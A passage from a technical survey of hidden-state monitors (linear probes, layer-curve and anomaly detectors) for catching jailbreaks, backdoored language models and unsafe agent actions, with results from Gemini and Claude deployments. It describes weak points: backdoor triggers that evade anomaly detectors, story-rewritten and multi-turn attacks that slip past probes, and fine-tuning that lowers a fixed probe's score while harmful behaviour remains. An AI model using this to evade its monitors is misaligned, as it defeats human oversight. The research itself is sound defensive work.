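A tensor is a table with more than two dimensions, and factorising it means approximating it with a small number of simple patterns. In principle, this could summarise all tokens and layers at once. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, took a more limited approach and built a separate tensor for each layer, with dimensions for prompts, tokens and coordinates of the hidden state. They approximated each entry as a sum of 20 products:

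$$x_{n,t,d} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{n,r}\, b_{t,r}\, c_{d,r}$$

Here $n$ is the prompt, $t$ the token and $d$ the coordinate. The numbers $a_{n,1}$ to $a_{n,20}$ summarise prompt $n$ at that layer, and a classifier trained on labelled prompts uses them to estimate the probability of a jailbreak. If the tensor had included layers as a fourth dimension, each pattern would also have had a weight for every layer, showing how strongly it appeared there.

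Kadali and Papalexakis made the model skip any layer whose classifier gave a probability above 0.7. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its usual safety refusals, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Since they counted garbled output as a successful defence, the 78% is not directly comparable with a detection rate. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same collection, and neither set included attacks optimised by an algorithm, such as GCG.

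According to Kadali and Papalexakis, some jailbreaks got through because they affected several layers weakly and did not push any one layer above 0.7. A joint score such as LCF's distance handles this case better because it can add up small deviations that separate decisions at each layer discard.

### An outside test of detectors with many layers

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares several detectors that use many layers with a method that does not use hidden states. "Functional" here refers to influence functions, not functional data analysis. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the model's loss on a new input rises and falls with its loss on trusted inputs. If it does not, the model is probably processing the new input differently.

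For comparison, they fitted Mahalanobis distances at eight layers of Gemma 2 2B and combined the scores. They did the same with Mahalanobis++, a variant that first rescales hidden states to the same length, and with TED, which tracks neighbour ranks through the layers. A fixed tag in the prompt triggers the first backdoor in the table, and a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer triggers the second. All figures are AUROCs.

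| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

TED, which follows the path, clearly outperformed the two distance-based detectors on the software-engineer backdoor but did much worse than them on Llama 3.1 8B. TED also differs from them in what it measures at each layer, so neither result isolates the effect of following the path. The comparison did not include LCF, whose displacements and covariance matrix might have done better than separate distances.

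The software-engineer backdoor is difficult for any detector that looks for unusual hidden states, because a biography of a software engineer is not unusual. The Mahalanobis detectors used over 4,000 clean examples and eight layers but did little better than chance. Functional attribution found the backdoor, but it took about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the others. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a fast hidden-state monitor first and applying their method only to the prompts it flags. That would save time, but any software-engineer prompt the monitor missed would never reach the second stage.

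## The case for a probe at one chosen layer

A probe is trained on labelled examples of the behaviour that matters to find the direction in the hidden state that separates bad inputs from normal ones. Unlike the anomaly detectors that missed the software-engineer backdoor, it does not need the input to be unusual. The third view is that one such direction, at a well-chosen layer, keeps information that a curve of summaries discards and takes almost no compute to check.

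A layer curve built from distances to (0, 0) has the same value for the hidden states (3, 4) and (−3, −4). A probe that uses only the first coordinate scores them 3 and −3. If attacks raise that coordinate and normal inputs lower it, the probe can separate attacks from normal inputs, while measuring the distance at 27 more layers would not recover the sign of that coordinate.

A curve of projections keeps the sign, but someone has to choose a direction at each layer, and choosing well usually requires labels. Mohammad and Bayazıt used labels to choose the directions for HERALD, so each point on its curve is much like the output of a probe. The best point alone was nearly as accurate as the whole curve.

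### Training a probe

The operator starts with examples of both kinds, runs each through the model once and saves the hidden states at the candidate layers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used about 3,200 labelled examples to train probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 hidden states at each layer, so the next step is to pool them into one vector $x$. Two simple choices are the last token's hidden state, which can draw on the whole prompt through attention, and the average over all tokens. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tried both and chose between them with validation data, which are labelled examples not used to fit the weights.

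The probe turns the pooled vector into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ define the direction, and $b$ shifts the score up or down. Training looks for the values that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a bad example and 0 for a normal one. The first term, the logistic loss, is large for confident mistakes. If $w^\top x + b$ is 2, then $p$ is 0.88, and the example adds 0.13 to the sum if it is bad but 2.13 if it is normal. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights could perfectly separate almost any 1,000 training examples, even with random labels, so success on the training data says little about how well a probe works.

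The operator chooses the layer by fitting a probe at each candidate layer and keeping the one that does best on validation data. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, Jiao and Anderson's probes did best at layer 22, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for each class) of 80.9%, compared with 79.0% at the last layer. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through the model.

The last step is to choose the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. With these weights, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in false alarms on ordinary prompts offsets a rise of one percentage point in missed attacks.

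### The cost per token

The monitored model computes its hidden states anyway, so the only extra work is multiplying them by the probe's weights. This takes one multiplication and one addition per coordinate. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that is about 8,200 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, nearly a million times as many.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Probing every layer also takes little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated that a probe on all 46 layers of a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers needs about 377,000 operations per token. This is about 1/20,000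 of the computation that a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs. Saving computation is therefore a strong reason to use probes instead of separate classifiers, but only a weak reason to probe one layer instead of all of them.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since deployed probes in Gemini based on their findings. The probes score only the user's input. The researchers' main difficulty was handling long inputs, because they had trained the probes on short prompts and some users submit whole code repositories.

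Averaging over tokens fails when a short harmful request is surrounded by a lot of code. If the 100 tokens of the request each have a log-odds of 5, and the 9,900 tokens of code each have −1, the average is −0.94 and the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest-scoring token instead would find the request, but every extra token would then add another chance of a false alarm.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It passes each hidden state through a small neural network, takes a weighted average of the scores in every window of ten tokens, and uses the highest window. Because of the neural network it is no longer a single direction, but it still uses one layer. They compared it with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to classify the same inputs:

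| Detector | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
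| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The selected probe handled them about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe did worse than Gemini on attacks that developed over several turns, missing 26% compared with Gemini's 14%, and on attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, missing 42% compared with 21%.

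The table may understate what a linear probe can do. On other classification tasks with the open model Gemma 2 9B, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.95 on the same model. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes, and those settings may also have lowered the linear probes' scores in the cyberattack tests.

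All these probes use the same layer, so the large differences between them come from how they combine tokens. A monitor that summarizes each prompt by its last token or by an average over tokens, as most of the layer-curve methods do, could lose the evidence of an attack in a long prompt before it analyzes the layers. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a probe that uses every layer.

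They also tried a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash handles the rest. The cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlapped.

### Anthropic's probes for Claude

Anthropic's probe monitors the reply as well as the prompt, producing a new score with each token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can begin with the same innocent sentences. If every token gets the label of its exchange, training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on that shared opening.

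Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual training. They average the probe's log-odds over the last 16 tokens, so that a stray score of 10 among fifteen scores of −2 gives −1.25 and no alarm. They then weight the loss at each token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged log-odds and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how uneven the weights are. A token at 3 then counts about 148 times as much as a token at −2. The probe can score the innocent opening as harmless at almost no cost, but a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is expensive. In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs only one stored number.

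Cunningham and colleagues tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get the model to give them information about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They set each threshold to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats. The best probe did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier did.

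That probe uses every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it, and probes with fewer layers were consistently worse. This is direct evidence against relying on one layer, from a company with practical reasons to keep its monitor simple. But it does not support the functional view, because the probe joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector, where the order of the layers makes no difference, and keeps every coordinate instead of reducing each layer to a number.

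In the production version, the probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them helps because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. In a December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. The low false-positive rate applies only to the complete system, since the probe alone would have blocked all the exchanges it escalated at that threshold.

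The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed by the single large classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested first. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added about 1% to computation. In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, testers found one serious weakness but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

### Hidden states against similarity profiles

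Neither company compared its probes with layer curves. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, come closer, in a survey and test of methods that look for the causes of a language model's behaviour. Three of their detectors measure hidden states during a single run of the model, and each has a small neural network that makes the final decision:

- The first trains a logistic probe at every layer and uses the list of probabilities.
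- The second finds the centres of the benign and harmful training prompts at every layer, after ordinary PCA, and uses the distances to both centres and their ratio.
- The third averages the hidden states over all tokens and uses the cosine similarity between each layer's average and the next layer's.

The third list is an unsupervised layer curve, since labels play no part until the final classifier. These are the F1 scores, averaged here over three models (Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B):

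| Task | Probe probabilities | Distances to centres | Adjacent-layer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four jailbreak methods | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.872 |
| Four backdoors | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.726 |
| Three sets of toxic prompts | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.867 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.524 | 0.555 | 0.688 |

The detectors that use labels at each layer clearly performed better on everything except TruthfulQA. That exception means little, because the similarity profile's 0.688 is barely above the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging every prompt in a balanced test.

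The result supports using labels early, before the hidden state is reduced to one number, but it does not support using only one layer, because both winning detectors use measurements from every layer. The probe probabilities also form a layer curve, with more informative values than the similarities. Zhao and colleagues did not report how well the best single probe would have done or whether the order of the probabilities helped.

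The scores themselves should also be discounted somewhat. The benign prompts come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, while the jailbreaks come from AdvBench, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. False-positive rates can also be high. On one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the probe-based detector caught every triggered prompt with an F1 of 0.947. With equal numbers of benign and triggered prompts, that means it flagged about 11% of the benign ones. On TruthfulQA, Zhao and colleagues combined two sets of features that scored 0.526 and 0.476 on Llama 2 7B, and the combination scored 0.995. That increase is hard to explain, since both sets come from the same hidden states.

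### Selected layers against all layers

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests layer choice more directly. It is designed for models that take both images and text, and its direction comes from the model's vocabulary instead of from training. The direction was built from a collection of words that the model tends to use when it refuses, such as "sorry" and "illegal". It is a vector with a 1 for each of those words and a 0 for every other word. At each layer, HiddenDetect converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, as the model does after its final layer, and takes the cosine similarity between these scores and the refusal vector.

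Jiang and colleagues chose the layers with only twelve prompts, six safe and six unsafe. They calculated how much higher the refusal score was for unsafe prompts at each layer, and kept the range of layers within which this gap exceeded the gap at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the range was layers 16 to 29. The detector's score is the area under the refusal curve over that range. Despite the name, this area is just a sum in which the two end layers count half, and for the comparison below Jiang and colleagues used a plain sum. The figures are AUROCs:

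| Layers in the sum | Text jailbreaks (FigTxt) | Requests written in images (FigImg) | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected layers | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |
| All layers | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| All except the selected layers | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |

HiddenDetect did better on all three benchmarks when it left out the other layers, and on FigImg this turned a weak detector into a useful one. Yet Cunningham and colleagues found that leaving out layers hurt performance. The likely reason is that their probe learns a separate weight for every coordinate at every layer, so it can give almost no weight to a layer that adds only noise. HiddenDetect weights every layer equally, so it can remove that noise only by excluding the layer. Careful selection thus matters most when there are too few labels to learn the weights. HiddenDetect also keeps a block of 14 layers, so its result supports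 choosing layers but not choosing just one.

### One layer against several in agent safety

Jiao and Anderson compared using one layer with using several, on the same training data. Their system, TACIT, classifies complete records of AI agents' work, including the user's request, the agent's messages and its calls to tools such as email or payment systems. A second model, Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, processes the finished record, and TACIT classifies that model's hidden states, not the agent's.

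Jiao and Anderson tested three versions: a linear probe at one layer, an average of the scores of several fitted probes, and a method that selects the most informative coordinates at each layer and combines them across layers. The first two columns below give the average macro-F1 on six benchmarks when all six contributed training data. For the last two columns, they left each benchmark out of training in turn and then tested on it.

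| Version | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B, benchmark left out | Llama-3.1-8B, benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at one layer | 80.7 | 81.6 | 62.6 | 58.3 |
| Several probes | 85.4 | 85.1 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| Multi-layer | 86.2 | 85.4 | 65.7 | 63.5 |

The probe at one layer is a strong baseline. The best existing guard model, AgentDoG, averaged 62.3 in the first test, 18 points less than the probe on Qwen3-4B. (AgentDoG had not trained on these benchmarks, so the comparison flatters the probe. With the benchmark left out, AgentDoG averaged 61.1, between the probe's two results.)

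More complex versions added four to six points in the first test. It is unclear how much of this comes from the additional layers, because averaging several probes gave most of the gain, and the multi-layer version has about 3 million trained parameters, compared with 5,121 for the single probe on Qwen3-4B. The multi-layer version raised the score only from 95.0 to 97.0 on R-Judge, but from 65.1 to 76.9 on AgentDojo, where an agent may carry out instructions that an attacker has planted in its data. Evidence from several depths may matter more for such cases, in which no single message looks harmful.

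In TACIT, probing a single layer saves about 39% of the second model's computation, because that model only judges the record and can stop at layer 22. A monitor inside the deployed model saves nothing this way, since that model has to run all its layers to answer the user. The saving does not require a single layer, however, because TACIT's multi-layer version still scored 85.3 when it used only the layers up to 22.

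### Labels for attacks nobody has seen

A probe learns from examples, and operators have no examples of attacks that haven't been invented yet. This can greatly reduce a probe's performance. When Jiao and Anderson left a benchmark out of training, the one-layer probe's score on Qwen3-4B fell by 18 points on average, and from 77.5 to 41.7 on TraceSafe, a benchmark of faulty tool calls.

One cause is that different kinds of harm can lie in different directions. Jiao and Anderson estimated one direction for harmful content and another for unsafe tool use, such as making a payment the user had only asked the agent to review. The two directions were almost at right angles in most layers. In a test on a single benchmark, they then removed what the two kinds of harm had in common and trained a classifier for each. Each classifier had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on its own kind of harm and only 0.30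 to 0.37 on the other.

Defenders of probes can reply that the label should describe the harm rather than the attack. Jailbreaks change constantly, much more than the requests inside them. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed only 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, even though its training data contained no examples from that set. But the same probe missed 42% of rewritten attacks, which suggests that the argument is weaker when an attack disguises the request itself.

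A probe fails for backdoors with unknown triggers because the operator does not know which inputs to label. An anomaly detector might still detect them. The two monitors can run together because both use hidden states that the model has already computed, but their false alarms would add up.

### Finding the layer and keeping it

With labels, searching for the best layer takes little more time than running the model once on each training example. That run gives the hidden states at every layer, and fitting a few dozen logistic regressions to them is fast by comparison. The choice may not need to be exact, since the best layer and the last one differed by only 1.9 points on Qwen3-4B.

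Those are averages over many examples, however, and the best layer can differ between attacks. Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal peaked at a later layer for jailbreaks than for direct requests, and later still when part of the request was in an image. For one backdoor, the single-layer version of Min and colleagues' anomaly detector missed most of the triggered prompts that the full version caught. An all-layer probe removes the need to choose a layer and adds a few hundred thousand operations per token, but it has more weights to fit, so it probably needs more labels.

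The layer and direction are also specific to one version of one model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests an extreme case by fine-tuning language models to lower a probe's score. When the probe stayed fixed, its score quickly fell but the harmful behaviour remained. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, the behaviour improved, and a new probe trained afterwards could still detect harmfulness about as well as one trained on the original model. Ordinary updates do not target the probe, but an operator would still be wise to refit and retest it after each one. Monitors based on curves also need new calibration data after an update, but not new labels.

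### Surface wording

A probe might learn that words such as "exploit" and "payload" are common in attacks, and flag anyone who uses them. Including harmless examples on the same subject partly addresses this. Kramár and colleagues included requests, selected and labelled by security experts, that only resemble attacks, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. Their selected probe flagged 6.7% of these in testing, about ten times its rate on harmless coding prompts, so the subject does raise the score. But Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%, so a full language model can make the same mistake.

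Jiao and Anderson ran a stricter test with 180 pairs of agent records from TraceSafe. The records in each pair had identical messages and the same final action, and differed only in the description of the tool the agent used. In one pair, the safe version described a login tool with fields called "username" and "password", while the unsafe version called them "u" and "p" without explanation, so nothing marked which field was secret. A single direction in Qwen3-4B's hidden states ranked the unsafe record higher in 98% of pairs. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool the agent never used, the edited record ranked higher in only 54% of pairs, close to chance. The direction therefore responded to the edit mainly when the agent used the edited tool, which word-matching alone would not explain.

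However, they estimated that direction from other pairs of the same kind. The test shows that the information is present at one layer and that a linear probe can find it with the right labels. A probe trained on ordinary benchmarks might still rely on easier cues. The drop to 41.7 on TraceSafe when that benchmark was left out of training suggests that their probe did.

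## Does the order of the layers carry information?

Cunningham and colleagues' best probe for Claude joins the hidden states of all layers into one vector, so it would work just as well with the layers in any other order. Treating layer scores as a curve makes sense only if information about which layers are adjacent improves detection. One can prove with simple algebra that many methods for curves don't use this information.

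### Scores that survive a shuffle

Suppose an operator shuffles the layers, so that the score from layer 7 comes first, the score from layer 2 comes second, and so on. The operator uses the same new order for every input, in calibration and in use, and refits the detector. A permutation matrix $P$ turns each list of layer scores $z$ into $Pz$. Its transpose undoes the shuffle, so $P^\top P = I$.

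An inner product with a mean curve, the score that Dadalto and colleagues use, stays the same:

$$(Pu)^\top(P\bar u) = u^\top P^\top P\,\bar u = u^\top\bar u$$

For the Mahalanobis distance over layer scores, the shuffle turns the mean $\mu$ into $P\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ into $P\Sigma P^\top$, whose inverse is $P\Sigma^{-1}P^\top$. The squared distance is then

$$(z-\mu)^\top P^\top\,P\Sigma^{-1}P^\top\,P(z-\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

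Functional PCA without smoothing, on curves that share one grid, behaves in the same way. If $\psi$ is a component with variance $\eta$, so that $\Sigma\psi = \eta\psi$, then

$$(P\Sigma P^\top)(P\psi) = P\Sigma\psi = \eta\,(P\psi)$$

The shuffled component is therefore a component of the shuffled data, with the same variance. Every curve keeps its component scores, so both alarm scores, $T^2$ and $Q$, stay the same. (This assumes that all layers have equal weight, or that each layer keeps its weight when it moves.)

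In the five-layer network, PCA flags the zigzag of +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 across three neighbouring layers because it breaks the usual correlation. The residual would still be 0.027 if those layers were far apart.

Band depth and the functional boxplot don't depend on the order of the layers either, since they compare a curve with limits at each layer separately and then combine the results. An isolation forest doesn't depend on the order either, apart from its random choices. TED++ and MTK, which both follow an input's path through the layers, should therefore still detect the same attacks if their rank sequences are scrambled.

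### Two curves with one score

Two inputs might have the curves A = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8) and B = (0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3). Curve A rises steadily and curve B jumps up and down, but both have an inner product of 0.9 with the flat reference curve (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

HERALD's curvature feature, the mean absolute second difference, easily separates A from B. For A, the two second differences are 0.1 − 2(0.3) + 0.6 = 0.1 and 0.3 − 2(0.6) + 0.8 = −0.1, so the feature equals 0.1. For B, they are 1.2 and −0.8, so it equals 1.0.

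Curves A and B can be separated without using the order of the layers. Suppose normal curves average A, with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each layer and no correlation between layers. Curve B then deviates from A by 7, −2, 0 and −5 standard deviations, so its Mahalanobis distance is about 8.8, while A's is 0. The inner product misses this difference because its flat reference weights all layers equally. The Mahalanobis distance detects it because it compares each layer with that layer's normal values, and it doesn't change if the layers of every curve are shuffled in the same way.

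### What a shuffle can remove

Curves A and B contain the same four numbers, so they become identical if the layer labels are lost. A shuffle that is the same for every input does not lose the labels. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, a study of image models whose first author also led *Mysteries of the Deep*, express the difference with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells about another:

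$$I(A;T) = I(A;B) + I(A;T\mid B)$$

Here $A$ is what the detector should determine, such as whether an image is unfamiliar, $T$ is the ordered path, and $B$ is the same collection of states without layer labels. The last term is the information that only the labelled order provides. A fixed shuffle of the layers cannot reduce this information, because a known shuffle can be reversed. A different random shuffle for each input would destroy it.

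A list of layer scores in a fixed but scrambled order contains all the data in the curve. The true order adds only advance knowledge about which scores should be similar.

### Where the order enters

Smoothing uses this advance knowledge directly, because it penalises differences between neighbours. Putting the layers of curve A in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 gives (0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8) and raises the mean absolute second difference from 0.1 to 0.8. A roughness penalty would flatten the shuffled curve much more than the original. Registration also needs the true order, since shifting or stretching a curve along a scrambled axis has no useful meaning. Sequence models, such as the GRU that Mohammad and Bayazıt tried in place of HERALD's features, also depend on the order.

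Derivatives depend on the order, but they do not always help. Replacing the scores $z_1, \dots, z_L$ with the first score and all the differences between neighbours is an invertible linear change, $z \mapsto Az$. The squared Mahalanobis distance becomes

$$(z-\mu)^\top A^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A(z-\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

A detector with a full, well-estimated covariance matrix gains nothing from differences, because it already accounts for them. Differences can change the result if the detector drops the first score, ignores correlations or shrinks its covariance matrix. They can also help as part of a nonlinear feature, such as HERALD's curvature.

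### A curve classifier is a constrained probe

The same reasoning connects curves with the probes that train on complete hidden states. Suppose each layer's score is a projection, $x_l = v_l^\top h_l$, of the hidden state $h_l$ on a chosen direction $v_l$. On a grid of layers, functional logistic regression computes the log-odds

$$\alpha + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\beta_l x_l = \alpha + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(\beta_l v_l)^\top h_l$$

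This is a linear probe on the concatenated hidden states of all layers, with weights $w_l = \beta_l v_l$ at layer $l$. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary all-layer probe has about 100,000 free weights. Fixing the directions $v_l$ leaves 28 weights, one per layer, and writing $\beta$ as a sum of six smooth bumps reduces these to six. Every classifier in the smallest of these families also belongs to the largest.

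Smoothness can therefore help only as regularisation, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Suppose five neighbouring layers all have a true coefficient of 1, and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 1. Averaging them reduces the standard error to about 0.45. But if the true coefficients are 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, the average is about 1, and the classifier loses most of the signal at the middle layer.

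The result does not apply to every layer curve. HERALD uses cosines, which are linear only after each hidden state has been scaled to the same length, and distances from normal examples are not linear at all. The comparison with a probe is fair only if the probe is also regularised. The usual penalty on the squared weights does not depend on the order of the layers, so it is a natural alternative to compare with a roughness penalty.

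### General and specialised outlier detectors

Herrmann and Scheipl found that a general-purpose detector worked about as well on ordinary curves as methods designed for functional data. This detector also ignores the order of the points. It uses only the distances between curves, which are sums of squared differences at each point, so shuffling the points of every curve in the same way would not change its results.

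The comparison between the general detector and specialised methods used four kinds of synthetic curves, with 500 datasets for each kind and each share of outliers (1%, 5% and 10%). The general detector beat total variation depth on all four kinds. Directional outlyingness measures how far a curve lies from the centre at each point and how much this varies. The general detector did better than this method on two kinds, equally well on one, and worse on a mixture of several kinds of shape outlier.

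Two further methods warp the axis to separate differences in timing from differences in height, so they do depend on the order. They did worst overall, and did badly even on the two kinds of data where the outliers differed from normal curves in their timing, which is the situation they seem best suited to. A general detector can detect unusual timing from the values at fixed points alone, because a late peak changes those values.

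Changing the distance sometimes mattered more than using the order. For outliers that deviate over only a short stretch, Herrmann and Scheipl replaced squares with tenth powers:

$$d_{10}(x,y) = \Bigl(\sum_j |x_j-y_j|^{10}\Bigr)^{1/10}$$

A deviation of 0.1 at ten points and a deviation of 0.3 at one point produce nearly the same Euclidean distance, about 0.32 and 0.30. Using tenth powers instead of squares changes the distances to 0.13 and 0.30, so the isolated deviation stands out. This change made detection nearly perfect, even though the new distance also ignores the order of the points. Dynamic time warping, which uses the order when it stretches one curve to match another, gave only a small improvement on a set of arrowhead outlines.

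Most of these curves have many more points than a language model has layers, and the datasets included unlabelled outliers, whereas a monitor usually has a clean calibration set. Herrmann and Scheipl were also testing their own proposal. Even so, the results count against the idea that a detector must use the order of the points just because the data are curves.

### Truth as a Trajectory

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that order matters inside language models. Its detector, TaT, classifies proposed answers to questions as correct or incorrect. The researchers append the answer to the question, run the text through a model such as Llama-3.1-8B, and record the displacement at every layer for every token. They arrange the displacements in one sequence, with all the layers of the first token followed by all the layers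 of the second, and so on. A text of 50 tokens gives 1,600 displacements.

An LSTM network processes this sequence one item at a time, updating a small memory at each step. Its final memory determines the predicted probability that the answer is correct. Each item is a full displacement vector of 4,096 numbers, so TaT retains far more information than a layer curve does.

Damirchi and colleagues first tried hand-made measures much closer to layer curves, including velocity (the length of each displacement), acceleration (the change in velocity from layer to layer) and two kinds of curvature. Velocity worked best, but no measure consistently matched the model's own accuracy at choosing answers. Results were even less consistent on Qwen2.5-14B. The test was generous because the researchers used the correct answers to look for rules that worked. Using only the last token, or averaging over tokens,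 made the measures worse.

The LSTM did much better, especially on datasets it had not trained on. Damirchi and colleagues trained it on one of eight question-answering datasets at a time and tested it on the others and a ninth. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the answer's last token at the middle layer. With Llama-3.1-8B, TaT had higher average accuracy than the probe on unfamiliar datasets in all eight cases, by 0.8 to 11.7 points. With Qwen2.5-14B, on fewer datasets, it led by 9 to 17 points.

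A poor choice of layer explains little of this. For the three training sets on which Damirchi and colleagues tried other layers, the best layer improved the probe's average by only one to two points. Oddly, TaT scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. Excluding the BoolQ result reduces TaT's lead over the probe for ARC-Challenge training from 8.8 points to 4.2.

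The test closest to monitoring is on toxic text. When trained on one collection and tested on ToxiGen, which contains subtler hate speech, TaT reached 84.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 79.6% for the probe. An LSTM given the hidden states reached 82.0%, and on Qwen2.5-14B it beat TaT by 83.5% to 82.3%. Results for states and displacements were also mixed on question answering. With training on ARC-Challenge, the states averaged 83.6% on unfamiliar datasets and the displacements 79.3%, but with training on OpenBookQA the displacements scored seven points higher. A token's displacements determine all its hidden states apart from a common starting vector, so taking differences removes little information.

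### What the order-blind baseline leaves open

To test whether the sequence matters, Damirchi and colleagues built an order-blind alternative. It passes each displacement through the same small network, averages the results and classifies the average. They also tried LSTMs with only part of the grid of tokens and layers. These are average accuracies on unfamiliar datasets with Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the classifier uses | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
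|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one token at the middle layer | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| LSTM, all tokens at the middle layer | 70.4 | 70.8 | not reported |
| LSTM, final token at all layers | 73.7 | 76.1 | not reported |
| Order-blind network, all tokens and layers | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| LSTM, all tokens and layers (TaT) | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |

The full LSTM beat the order-blind network by 3.6 to 6.1 points. Damirchi and colleagues conclude that both the updates and their order matter. That may be true, but the comparison does not show that the order of the *layers* matters.

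One problem is that the sequence also contains word order. The order-blind network averages over tokens, so it cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" except through what the language model has already encoded in each hidden state. It also gives the last token, which can draw on the whole text, no more weight than any other. On ARC-Easy, the LSTM that used only the final token did nearly as well as the full version and 3.3 points better than the order-blind network, which had every token. Averaging over tokens may therefore account for much of the order-blind network's deficit.

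The average also discards the layer labels, which makes the order-blind network a weaker baseline than the detectors people propose as alternatives to curves. Those detectors, such as a Mahalanobis distance or an ordinary all-layer probe, ignore which layers are neighbours but still use which layer each number came from.

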